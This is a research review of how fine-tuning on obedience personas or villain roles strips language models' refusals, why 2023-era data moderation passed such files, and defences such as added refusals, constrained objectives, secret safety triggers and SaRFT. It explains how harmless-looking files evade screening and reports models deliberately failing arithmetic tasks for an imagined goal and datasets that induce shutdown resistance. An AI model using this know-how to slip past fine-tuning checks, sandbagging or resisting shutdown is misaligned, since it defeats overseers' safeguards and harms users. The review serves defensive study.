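A model's claims about itself are weak evidence of how it behaves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen2.5 32B on six narrow kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others identified themselves as aligned AI systems. Similarly, a model that declares its absolute obedience may only have learned to make the declaration.

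### Training on a written character

The helpful-only study also tested a remedy, for which the researchers wrote a constitution that sets out how a helpful-only model should behave and why. They added conversations with questions about the constitution to both stages of training. During reinforcement learning, a judge model scored answers for how well they followed the constitution. In a fuller version, the researchers also trained the model between the two stages on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

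Compared with training on harmful compliance alone, both versions reduced emergent misalignment and expressions of regret, and made the models more likely to refuse when the system prompt told them to. Without that instruction, the models still complied with nearly all harmful requests. *G* therefore rose. The Qwen models also gave fewer censored answers. After the fuller training, Haiku 4.5 rarely mentioned the constitution in its reasoning but acted in line with it. With only the added conversations, it often cited particular entries or reminded itself that it had no reason to refuse.

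Some models refused on command, but the researchers point out that they had to specify behaviours like this, which did not follow from a general description of a helpful-only model. A fairer test of obedience would use orders that neither the constitution nor the training conversations cover.

Other faults remained:

- The models still often went along with users' delusions, although the training included material meant to prevent this.
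- They showed more misalignment when they answered without reasoning first.
- Asked whether they had been trained to be harmless or only helpful, the models with the fuller training often gave the wrong answer.
- Users who mentioned a bereavement or a breakup while asking about something else often got no word of sympathy, though a system prompt that called for compassion partly restored it.

Training on the synthetic documents also introduced a new fault. In one test, a model has to solve simple arithmetic problems after reading that a good score will get in the way of a goal in its system prompt. Models trained on the documents deliberately did worse much more often than the original models did. This could count as obedience when the developer had assigned the goal. But the trained models sometimes did it with no assigned goal, and their reasoning then referred to an imaginary one, such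 as getting deployed. In those cases the model disobeyed without refusing, since it appeared to do the task but failed on purpose.

### Unwilling or unable

A model that ignores an order to refuse may have lost the ability to follow any orders. In *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed the refusals of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B by three methods: supervised training on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and abliteration. All the resulting models scored near or above 4.5 out of 5 for harmfulness on AdvBench. They then put a short instruction before each request, asking the model to consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse.

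After reinforcement learning, the instruction cut the harmfulness score from 4.99 to 1.53 for Qwen and from 4.98 to 2.56 for Llama. After supervised training, it made almost no difference: the score fell from 4.54 to 4.29 for Qwen and from 4.83 to 4.78 for Llama. When asked to audit harmful requests, the reinforcement-trained models could still identify them as policy violations, but the supervised models had largely lost this ability.

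Kabir and Tiganj conclude that supervised training destroyed the models' awareness of harm, but the training also damaged other abilities. On a test of following simple instructions, Qwen's score fell from 68.9% to 24.9% and Llama's from 60.3% to 23.6%. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 84.6% to 0.7%. The models might ignore an instruction to reflect because they have become worse at following instructions in general, including instructions about formatting.

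Ordering a model to refuse a harmless subject would help show whether it can follow orders to refuse. If it declines all questions about cooking when told to, but still answers harmful requests when told to decline those, it can follow such orders and its failure is specific to harmful requests. The cooking order also doesn't require the model to recognise harm.

### Models trained only on harmless obedience data

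This evidence applies to identity-shifting data only by analogy, because that data contains no harmful requests or compliant answers to them. The researchers' own helpful-only models were trained on both, as were the supervised models of Kabir and Tiganj. The only hint about the effect of obedient wording comes from the reader who commented on the helpful-only study and had spent a week on similar experiments. That reader reported informally that harmful answers in an explicitly obedient or enthusiastic style caused far more misalignment than the same type of answer in a neutral style. Those examples were also harmful, unlike identity-shifting data.

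The closest test on the original data is by Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*. They trained one copy of Llama 2 on the ten persona examples and another on ten explicitly harmful ones, then picked versions that were about equally harmful, with GPT-4 rating the answers of both at about 4.5 out of 5 on average.

Leong and colleagues report that both models were about as harmful without the system prompts from the training data. This partly fills a gap in the 2023 experiment, which tested the trained models only under the obedience prompt. If they removed the prompts only for testing, which is the more likely reading of their description, then Llama 2 also lost refusals in conversations that did not order it to obey. If they also trained without the prompts, the result shows only that training on the data can make a model harmful without such an order.

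The persona model's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as the original model's did at every layer. In this sense it could still recognise harm, so it had the information it would need to obey an order to refuse harmful requests. In the model trained on harmful examples, the separation weakened sharply after layer 19.

It made little use of that information. Leong and colleagues supplied the beginning of a refusal and let each model continue. Even after 50 tokens of refusal, the models still produced unsafe answers about half as often as with no supplied opening, and the persona model was generally the worse of the two. By contrast, in the earlier experiment on opening words, the base version of Llama 2 seldom gave a harmful answer after the beginning of a refusal, even without safety training. The two experiments used different requests and judges, but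 persona training seems to have damaged more than the first words of a refusal.

The researchers then added Meta's default system prompt, which rules out harmful content, but it helped only a little. This is the closest thing to the order-to-refuse test on a model trained only on harmless obedience data, and it suggests that the training broke the model's refusals. The model could still be obeying the user, as its persona is meant to. The prompt also asks for safe answers only in general terms, which is weaker than an order to refuse.

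After ordinary fine-tuning, the same prompt works much better. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama 2 on school mathematics without a safety prompt and tested it on 400 harmful requests. It answered 11.0% of them harmfully with the prompt format used in training, and 1.1% when Meta's prompt was added. A second model, trained with a different format, answered 46.4% harmfully without Meta's prompt and 1.0% with it. With Meta's prompt, the first model still solved 30.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 33.4% without it, and the second solved 21.8%, compared with 33.1%, so neither was refusing everything. A model can therefore lose many of its refusals and still respond to an instruction to be safe. The persona-trained Llama 2 seems to have lost much of both, although Leong and colleagues measured this only after supplying the start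 of a refusal.

Most of the other tests have no reported result for persona data.

| Test | Models trained to comply with harmful requests, or stripped of refusals | Models trained only on harmless obedience data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no order to refuse | Nearly all comply | Comply with most in several studies |
| Developer orders refusal | Most helpful-only models still comply | One near-equivalent on Llama 2, with little effect |
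| User orders refusal | Not reported | Not reported |
| Questions about an earlier harmful answer | Several express regret | Not reported |
| User expresses a delusion | Most go along with it | Not reported |
| Questions that reveal emergent misalignment | Some models give misaligned answers | Not reported |
| Recognition of harmful requests | Depends on the training method | Intact inside Llama 2 |

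Asking a model about an earlier answer would be an especially useful test of the persona data, because the agent in the ten examples promises to hold no opinions about what the user asks. If a model trained on them apologised for a harmful answer while still using its obedient name, it would have learned the name and the compliance without the character that was supposed to connect them.

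## Why moderation of training data passes these examples

Companies that fine-tune models for customers usually screen the uploaded examples before training, a step known as data moderation. The obedience examples passed this screening in 2023, and a simple argument suggests that such examples always will:

1. Data moderation judges what a text says.
2. The danger lies in what training on the text does to a model.
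3. Nobody can work out that effect by reading the examples one at a time.

Each of these premises is only partly true. If they were all completely true, even a perfect judge of content would pass some files that remove a model's refusals when it is trained on them.

### What the 2023 tools flagged

Qi and colleagues ran moderation tools on the ten persona examples and on 100 explicitly harmful examples. Two of the tools, Perspective and Detoxify, score a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.7 or more as a flag.

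| Tool | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged | Persona examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 17% | 21% | None |
| Perspective | 4% | 17% | None |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% | None |
| GPT-4 judge, reading request and answer together | 100% | 100% | None |

OpenAI's automatic screening of uploaded files stopped neither dataset. All these results are from 2023 and don't describe current tools.

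A service can reject a whole file over a few bad examples, so the low rates in the first three rows matter less than they seem to. If a tool has an independent 17% chance of catching each harmful request, it has about an 84% chance (1 − 0.83¹⁰) of flagging at least one in a file of ten. Rejecting a file over a single flag would be too strict for large files, because a tool that wrongly flags one harmless example in 1,000 would flag about ten in a harmless file of 10,000. No threshold for the number of flags would catch the persona examples, because they produce no flags.

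The GPT-4 judge recognised every harmful example, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain why it passed the persona data. It was instructed to check whether an answer broke the usage policy, and a promise of obedience or a pasta recipe doesn't. When Xie and colleagues later told GPT-4.1-mini to look for implicit harm as well, it flagged the obedience examples and correctly explained that they were meant to make a model answer any question. The 2023 failure was therefore partly due to the judge's instructions. But the later test included no honest persona files, so it can't show how many of those GPT-4.1-mini would also flag.

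### The same file can have different effects

A training file's effect depends on the model and the training method. For example, when Mukherjee and colleagues trained their five models to give unsafe advice about extreme sports, the slope describing the spread of unsafe advice to medical questions was 0.16 for Olmo 3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four. The company that runs the training knows the model and the method, unlike someone who sees only the file.

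Other evidence suggests that many effects do carry over from one model to another. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but make a small Qwen model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it were the nineteenth century. They then trained five other models on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, all five models became more likely to show the behaviour. For the nineteenth-century persona, the figure was 85%.

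These figures count any statistically significant increase, and many increases were modest. Effects that automated auditors had predicted from the data appeared in all five other models 84% of the time, compared with 53% for effects that none of the auditors had predicted. A screen that relies on results from other models would therefore be least reliable for the files that a reader is most likely to miss.

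### Predicting side effects by reading

Ye and colleagues also tested whether people can foresee these effects. They showed machine-learning researchers 64 of the datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. The participants saw ten examples at first and could open all 150 or so. The 21 who passed an attention check made 168 predictions, typically spending under three minutes on each.

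In 63% of cases, they named a behaviour that the dataset caused, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, was correct in 86% of cases. Random guessing scored as high as 50% because most datasets caused several behaviours and any of them counted as correct.

Both scores are hard to interpret because about 67% of the datasets made the trained model more likely to resist shutdown. A participant who gave that answer every time, without reading the data, would have scored slightly higher than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave the same answer when it failed to find the intended behaviour. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly detected something in the data that people missed, but it still failed on 43% of the datasets. Larger models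 were not reliably better at the task.

The effect of the obedience examples should be much easier to predict. Ye and colleagues searched for natural-looking datasets whose effects are hard to predict, whereas every system prompt in the ten persona examples includes an order to obey. A moderator also only has to judge whether the file will weaken refusals, rather than choose among eight behaviours.

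A developer can miss a side effect even in data it chose itself. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After the model's release, the dataset turned out to have made the model more dishonest.

The claim that nobody can judge examples one at a time is true of a reader who has only the text. It is less true of a tool that has the model. Let *R* be a measure of how strongly the model refuses a set of harmful test requests, such as the average log-probability of a refusal. For one small training step on *m* examples,

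$$\Delta R \approx -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla R \cdot \nabla \ell_i$$

As before, η is the step size and ∇ℓᵢ is the direction that most increases the penalty on example *i*. ∇*R* is the direction that most increases refusals. Each example has its own term in the sum, so a tool can estimate each example's contribution separately. A friendly answer about gravity might have a large negative term for reasons that aren't visible in its wording.

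The estimate holds only for small steps, since both gradients change as the weights change. Most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss of refusals came after the third pass over the persona data, so an estimate made before training could be far from the final result.

### Four personas a reviewer might see

Instructing reviewers to look for implicit harm works only if they can distinguish the obedience examples from legitimate personas. Four invented cases show how difficult this can be.

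A shop that trains its assistant to use a new name and a cheerful tone is doing ordinary product work. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists tone and style among the reasons to train a model. Nobody has shown that a new name alone weakens refusals, so a rule against new identities would block many honest customers for an uncertain benefit.

A hotel might fine-tune a model to play a butler who begins every answer with "Certainly, sir". Its training file would look much more like the 100-example obedience set, in which every answer also begins deferentially, carries out an everyday task and refuses nothing. The butler never promises to obey every order, but it isn't known whether leaving out that promise would preserve the model's refusals, so a reviewer has no good basis for passing or rejecting the file.

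If a game studio fine-tunes a model to play a villain, a content filter would be more likely to block a murderer's lines than those of a boastful hunter like Gaston. But Llama 3 lost about half of its refusals after fine-tuning on Gaston's lines. The violence of a villain's lines is therefore a poor guide to how much they weaken refusals.

Finally, a travel company trains a model to strictly follow its operator, the company that builds a product on the model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide recommends this type of training to correct failures to follow instructions. The wording may sound like the obedience prompt, but many of the examples could show the model declining to discuss anything except bookings, which might even strengthen refusals.

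The table compares typical versions of these files with the original obedience examples.

| Feature | Ten obedience examples | Shop assistant | Butler | Villain | Strict operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name or role | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Promise to carry out every instruction | Yes, from any user | No | Implied at most | No | Only the operator's |
| Model gives up its own principles | Yes | No | No | Perhaps | No |
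| Many near-identical sentences | Yes | Greetings only | Openings only | No | Perhaps |
| Examples of declining a request | No | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Yes |

The clearest sign of obedience data is a promise to obey users without limit, especially alongside a statement that the model has no principles of its own. An assistant for a shop or hotel seldom needs either. Repetition is supporting evidence, but reviewers can see it only by comparing examples across the file. The absence of refusals is weak evidence, because most harmless task data contains none.

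But a reviewer who relied on the promise would pass the villain file, which can weaken refusals without one. The promise identifies one known kind of persona data, but its absence doesn't show that a file is safe. A judge told to look for bad intentions has a similar limit, because the game studio has none.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Harmful files are probably rare, which makes even a good screen hard to use. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs would remove a model's refusals, and that a screen catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990, or about 500 jobs. Fewer than 2% of its roughly 509 flags would be correct.

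In general, if π is the share of harmful jobs, *t* the share of those that the screen catches and *f* the share of harmless jobs that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

In this example, *f* would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, or one wrong flag in 1,100 harmless jobs, for half of the flags to be right. Catching the tenth harmful job would hardly help, because almost all the errors are flags on harmless jobs.

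A service that rejected every flagged job would turn away about 55 honest customers for each harmful file it stopped, and many of them would probably be companies training models with personas. It could instead test the flagged models more thoroughly after training. If that test catches 90% of the harmful models and wrongly fails 1% of the harmless ones, about 13 of the 509 flagged jobs would fail it, and 8 of those would be harmful. This assumes that the errors of the two checks are independent, which is plausible for the butler persona, because its wording might trigger the screen even though the trained model still refuses harmful requests.

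The result also depends on which jobs count as harmful. Deliberate attacks may well be as rare as one job in 1,000, but accidental damage is probably more common, because ordinary task data also weakens refusals. If 500 of the 10,000 jobs noticeably weakened refusals, the same screen would catch 450 of them and wrongly flag 475 others, so almost half of its flags would be correct. A service that wants to protect a model's users has reason to count accidental damage too, because harmful answers are just as dangerous when the customer didn't intend them.

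### Measuring a file's pull on the model

Some screening methods try to estimate what a file will do to a particular model. Chen and colleagues' persona vectors offer one way to do this before training. The tool passes each training answer through the model, does the same with the answer the model would have given by itself, and measures how far apart the two lie along the vector:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big( h(x_i, a_i) - h(x_i, a_i') \big) \cdot \hat v$$

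In this formula, *x* is the system prompt and user's message, *a* is the answer in the file, and *a*′ is the model's own answer. The term *h* is the average activation over the answer, and *v̂* is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1. A large positive value means the file's answers show more of the trait than the model's own do, so training is likely to strengthen the trait. If the model already answers the same way, the value is close to zero and training has little to change.

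This comparison suits persona data because it can detect a change in manner even when the content is harmless. A villain's answers about delivery times should score higher on a trait such as malice than a cheerful shop assistant's, even if the villain says nothing dangerous. Zhao and colleagues used a related idea in their rough measure of harm in role-play lines, with mixed success.

For the obedience examples, the result would depend on which trait is chosen. A vector for evil could miss an agent that is obedient but not malicious, and the sycophancy vector had only a modest effect on refusals in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The most promising choice is probably a direction for compliance, like the one in *DataShield*.

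The obedience prompt may also keep ΔP small. It precedes every training example, so the original model may declare its obedience under it too. The model's answers would then resemble the file's, even though training on the file removes refusals. A careful screen would also generate the model's answers under a neutral prompt. The comparison would then include the prompt's effect, but this might also raise the scores of honest personas.

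Averaging can also hide a small group of harmful examples. In the mixture that Hu and colleagues tested, only one example in eleven had the persona, yet training on the mixture removed most refusals. If the other examples scored zero, the file's average score would be one eleventh of the persona examples' average. A screen should therefore check the highest-scoring examples separately.

For small files, training the model and testing it may be easier than screening the data. Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI less than $0.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten explicitly harmful examples. At that price, most of the expense is in testing the finished model. Testing also captures the effects of the order of the examples, the number of passes and the training method, which a reviewer can't determine from the file alone. Its main weakness is that it covers only the requests and system prompts the testers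 thought to try.

### What fine-tuning services check

Egler and colleagues list three points at which services now check for harm: the training file, the finished model, and the model's answers once it is in use. OpenAI and Microsoft both check the first two.

OpenAI publishes little about how it screens fine-tuning files. In a thread on its developer forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer quotes a rejection message saying that the file either contained too many examples that broke the usage policies or "attempts to create model outputs that violate" them. The second ground concerns the file's effect or purpose, which the 2023 judge was not instructed to assess. The customer reports that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged none of the examples, even at a very low threshold. If that is right, OpenAI's file screening differs from its public tool. But nobody has confirmed the account,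 and the rejection could equally have been a false positive.

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit advice. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. OpenAI's guide doesn't name a refusal test, but error messages that customers posted in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* refer to a check called "refusals_v3", which runs separately for categories such as hate and illicit content.

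Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the fine-tuning service's two checks as of 2025. Before training, the service checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if any exceeds a set severity. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the model and looks for the same four types of harm. Customers can't change the thresholds. Qi and colleagues noted that reading customers' data raises privacy concerns. Microsoft says it keeps only the decision on whether the customer may deploy the model.

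Based on this description, the ten obedience examples would very likely pass Microsoft's data check, since they contain none of the four types of harm. The test of the finished model is much more likely to detect the problem. After ten passes over the persona data, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied fully with all but 42 of the 330 harmful requests. Each of the 11 categories has 30 requests, so the model must have complied fully with at least one request in at least ten categories. Such a broad loss of refusals should show up in almost any set of harm categories, provided that the test uses a system prompt under which the model misbehaves.

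Less severe damage could be easier to miss. Qi and colleagues found that after a model was trained on ordinary data, its refusals fell most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Microsoft's four types of harm don't directly cover any of these. A persona that weakened refusals mainly in these areas might pass.

Neither company's guide states which system prompt the company uses for the test, so a persona that appears only under its own prompt might pass. A service could easily test under that prompt too, because the uploaded file already contains it.

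Tests of finished models produce false alarms too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer describes a model for planning data analysis that failed OpenAI's tests, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. Someone replied in the thread that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again.

The remaining check applies once the model is in use. Microsoft filters requests to its deployed models and their answers in real time, including for models that customers have fine-tuned. If an obedience-trained model writes instructions for violence, the filter can be applied to those instructions directly, without having to predict them from a harmless training file. This protection depends on the filter's categories and thresholds. It is absent when someone runs a model with public weights on their own computer, where no service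 checks the training data either.

At OpenAI, checks on new training files will soon matter much less. On May 7, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that are already fine-tuned will stay available until OpenAI retires their base models. Screening new files won't find any that passed the earlier checks despite having lost their refusals.

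## What preserves refusals when a model is given a persona

Data moderation lets most persona data through, so a provider that wants to keep a model's refusals needs other protections. It can add examples of refusals to the customer's training data, limit how much fine-tuning changes the model, or try to make the refusals more robust before anyone fine-tunes it. Researchers have tested some of these protections on the obedience data and others on fictional characters. The tests on obedience data show whether a protection withstands an attack, and those on characters also show whether the customer still gets the persona they wanted.

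### Adding refusals to the training data

The simplest protection is to train on refusals along with the persona. Qi and colleagues mixed harmful requests paired with refusals into three of their datasets and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixtures. Each cell gives the harmfulness rate, with the number of added refusals in brackets.

| Training data | No added refusals | Fewest | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
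| Ten persona examples | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| Alpaca, about 50,000 examples | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

Ten refusals removed most of the damage from the persona data, but not all of it. Under the same obedience prompt, the original model fully complied with none of the 330 requests, and the protected model complied with 43. The remaining harm was concentrated in those 43 answers. The protected model's average harmfulness score was 1.58, which puts the average for its other answers at about 1.07, so nearly all of the others were outright refusals.

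Qi and colleagues expected that the added examples would not fully restore the model's refusals, because the original model had learned to refuse partly through reinforcement learning, and the added examples only give it refusals to imitate. The persona examples also remain in the mixture, and they continue to push the model towards compliance because the objective adds up the penalties from both halves of the data.

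It may also matter whether the added refusals include the obedience prompt. If they don't, a model can fit both the refusals and the rest of the training data by refusing in ordinary conversations and obeying whenever the prompt appears. A provider could prevent this by putting the customer's system prompt before the refusals.

The ten refusals made up half of the training data. To match that share in a large file, a provider would have to double the file's size. In the Alpaca mixtures, refusals were at most about 2% of the data, and increasing them from 250 to 1,000 brought no clear benefit. Qi and colleagues left the effect on usefulness to later work. A model trained on so many refusals may start to decline harmless requests.

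### Limiting change in the first words

The evidence that refusals depend heavily on the opening of an answer suggests a different protection, which is to let training change the later words freely but hold the first few in place. Qi, Panda and colleagues did this in 2024 by replacing the usual training objective with

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} -\frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{orig}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)$$

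*x* is the system prompt and user's message, *y* is the target answer, and *t* is a token's position in that answer. The fraction compares a token's probability under the model being trained with its probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β*ₜ* sets how strict the limit is at each position.

The effect is easier to see in the size of the training signal. If a token has become ρ times as likely as it was in the original model, the new objective multiplies the usual signal for that token by

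$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start ρ is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once a token has become 100 times as likely, the weight depends on the token's position. For the first token, where β = 0.5, it is 0.18. For the second to fifth tokens, where β = 2, it is 0.0002, so training practically stops making the token more likely. For later tokens, where β = 0.1, it is still 0.77.

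With these limits, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 8.1% of the time after persona training, compared with 79.5% after ordinary training. For Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, the rate fell from 83.6% to 9.1%. The limits mostly had little effect on ordinary tasks. Llama 2 learned to summarise dialogues and write database queries almost as well as it did with ordinary training, but it solved 37.4% of school mathematics problems instead of 41.7%. The original model solved 25.5%, so the limits reduced the improvement from training by about a quarter.

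None of those tasks requires the model to adopt a new voice. Training a model to play a hotel butler who always begins with "Certainly, sir" would change the opening words of its replies, which this method protects. The conflict may be mild if the system prompt already describes the butler, because the original model would then give that opening a fair probability and training would have less to change. Nobody has reported how well a model learns a legitimate persona with this method.

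The method is now mainly of historical interest because it was tested on models from 2023 and 2024, but researchers have continued in the same direction. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method meant to keep the model considering a request's intent beyond the first words of its response. It reports an attack success rate of 0.0% after persona training and an average of 2.8% over three kinds of fine-tuning attack, better than the 2024 method. The tests again used Llama 2, so they don't show that the protection works on current models.

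*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) directly measures the probability that a response opens with a refusal, in five models fine-tuned on harmful code. The fine-tuning cut this probability from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. A protective method called SafeHold recovered 63% to 83% of the loss. The training examples were explicitly harmful, and persona data could have different effects.

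### Refusals tied to a private prompt

*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024) describes another protection, which uses the model's tendency to learn triggers. The provider adds a few refusals to the customer's file and puts a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of each, so the model learns to associate the string with refusing. Once the model is in use, the provider silently places the string before every conversation.

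On the 100 persona examples, the method cut Llama 2's attack success rate from 89.45% to 0.36%, or one request in 275, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 48.72% to 4.7%. Both results are slightly below the original models' rates of 3.27% and 5.45%. The judge only checked for refusal phrases, so the figures measure how often the models refused, but not how useful any remaining harmful answers were.

The protection also lowered scores on a set of science questions, from 50.68% to 49.32% for Llama 2 and from 68.23% to 65.24% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The persona training itself had a much larger effect, having already lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 82.49% to 68.23%. These scores don't measure whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

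Much of the protection depends on the string being present. After training on explicitly harmful data, Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 3.64% with the string and 26.18% without it. Training with eleven ordinary refusals and no string gave a rate of 34.91%. The method therefore suits a service that runs the model for its customers. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave the string out, and a customer who discovered it could add training examples that break the link between the string and refusal. The researchers chose random tokens partly to make the string harder to guess.

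This method also dates from the period of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. More recent methods that act while the model is running often change its activations instead of its prompt. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a gate that turns on steering towards refusal when it detects a harmful request. This cut the success rate of prompts that force the model to begin its reply agreeably from 98.2% to 3.3%. The gate never turned on by mistake in a general knowledge test with one model. A provider would still have to check the method on each fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can shift the refusal direction that the steering relies on.

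### Keeping the character but limiting the damage

For fictional characters, Zhao and colleagues developed Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning, or SaRFT. Its first step is the rough measure of harm that they applied to the lines of Gaston and Stephen Hawking, which compares a prompt describing the character with one that adds unsafe instructions. Each training answer *y* to a message *x* gets two scores:

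$$s_{\text{role}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{role}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)} \qquad\qquad s_{\text{unsafe}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)}$$

An example counts as suspect if its unsafe score is higher than its role score. Both scores have the same denominator, the probability under the original model with no system prompt, so the comparison depends only on the difference between the two prompts.

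The second step trains on all the examples but adds a penalty for the suspect ones:

$$L = L_{\text{all}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{suspect}} p_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)}$$

*L*_all is the ordinary training penalty, and λ sets the weight of the added one. The added term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's and is zero when they are the same. The ordinary penalty still includes the suspect lines, so the model still learns from Gaston's boasts, but the added term penalizes it for moving away from the original model.

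Zhao and colleagues trained three models on ten characters each. The refusal rates below are averages over the characters and three sets of harmful requests. The role-play score measures how much the wording of a model's answers overlaps with that of reference answers.

| Model | Refusals before training | Plain training | SaRFT | Role-play score, plain training | Role-play score, SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
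| Llama 3 8B | 95.06% | 72.97% | 87.08% | 26.62 | 26.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.31% | 81.31% | 91.98% | 26.44 | 26.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.10% | 91.44% | 95.15% | 28.58 | 28.69 |

SaRFT recovered about 64% of the lost refusals on Llama 3, 82% on Qwen and 56% on Gemma, with almost no loss in role-play score. It was less effective against jailbreaks. Llama 3 resisted 78.80% of them before training, 46.10% after plain training and 62.48% after SaRFT.

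Adding refusals to the data, which worked fairly well for the ten obedience examples, helped much less here. It raised Llama 3's average refusal rate only from 72.97% to 76.72%, and Gemma's rate fell below its level after training without the added refusals. ROSE, a method that changes how the model chooses each word without changing its weights, brought Llama 3's rate back up to 94.48%, but the model kept less than half of the role-play improvement from training.

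The choice of suspect lines matters less than SaRFT's design implies. When Zhao and colleagues applied the same penalty to randomly chosen lines, Llama 3 refused 82.86% of harmful requests, about 70% of the full method's gain. Even penalising only lines that the test had cleared gave a refusal rate of 82.26%. Most of the protection therefore comes from keeping the model near its old behaviour on any part of the data. Choosing suspect lines instead of random ones raised the refusal rate by about four percentage points. It also preserved more of the character, since random selection lowered the role-play score to 25.64.

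These tests covered models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the main results don't include refusals of harmless requests. SaRFT might also work poorly on obedience data. It relies on a difference between a prompt to play the character and a prompt to ignore moral limits, and the two would be nearly the same for an agent whose whole character is to obey without principles.

### Training an identity before release

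All of these methods need the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't count on that cooperation, so it has to build any protection into the model before release.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to preserve refusals partly by keeping the model's identity fixed. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, released in November 2026. Its developers ranked safety and the model's core identity as an AI assistant above its other principles, as "invariants" that no system prompt or user may override. They based this on the persona account and the work on the Assistant Axis, which suggest that a model is more likely to misbehave when it leaves its default character.

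Beam's supervised training includes conversations about the model's identity, half with Beam's own system prompt and half with a generic one. These make up only 0.48% of the examples in this stage. Reinforcement learning then uses ordinary questions about the model's identity and deliberate attempts to change it, and a judge scores the answers. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. It still seems to refuse many harmless requests, though this may be unrelated to the identity training.

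Pang and colleagues took a similar approach with their kind and principled character. They used personality tests because characters answer questions about their values differently, whereas most would give the same answer to a factual question.

Both projects put pressure on the character through text, either by trying to talk Beam out of its identity or by supplying the first words of a harmful answer. Anyone with the weights can instead train the model on a new identity.

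### Resistance to prompts and resistance to fine-tuning

Tests with hostile prompts measure how likely a model is to refuse across many system prompts and user messages, but with only one set of weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights. However many prompts the model withstands, the results don't show how quickly refusals disappear as the weights move away from the ones tested.

The original experiment is the clearest example, because GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the obedience prompt almost perfectly until training on ten examples undid its refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues found something similar with a version of Llama 2 that they had trained to return to refusing after a harmful opening. That training had cut the success rate of an automated attack on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%, and of an attack that samples many different answers from 54.9% to 11.3%. Fine-tuning on persona data still raised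 the model's attack success rate to 53.9%, but this was lower than for the ordinary version, so the earlier training still gave some protection.

Latent Personality Alignment, the adversarial training on personality statements, has the same gap. Its low attack success rates were measured on plain requests and jailbreak prompts, so they provide little evidence of how later training on a persona would affect refusals.

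Some researchers harden models specifically against fine-tuning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tested three such defences. Before fine-tuning, all the models refused every harmful prompt. After fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, one model kept 50% of its refusals and another kept 20%. The 20% figure is uncertain, because a repeat of the identical run kept 40%.

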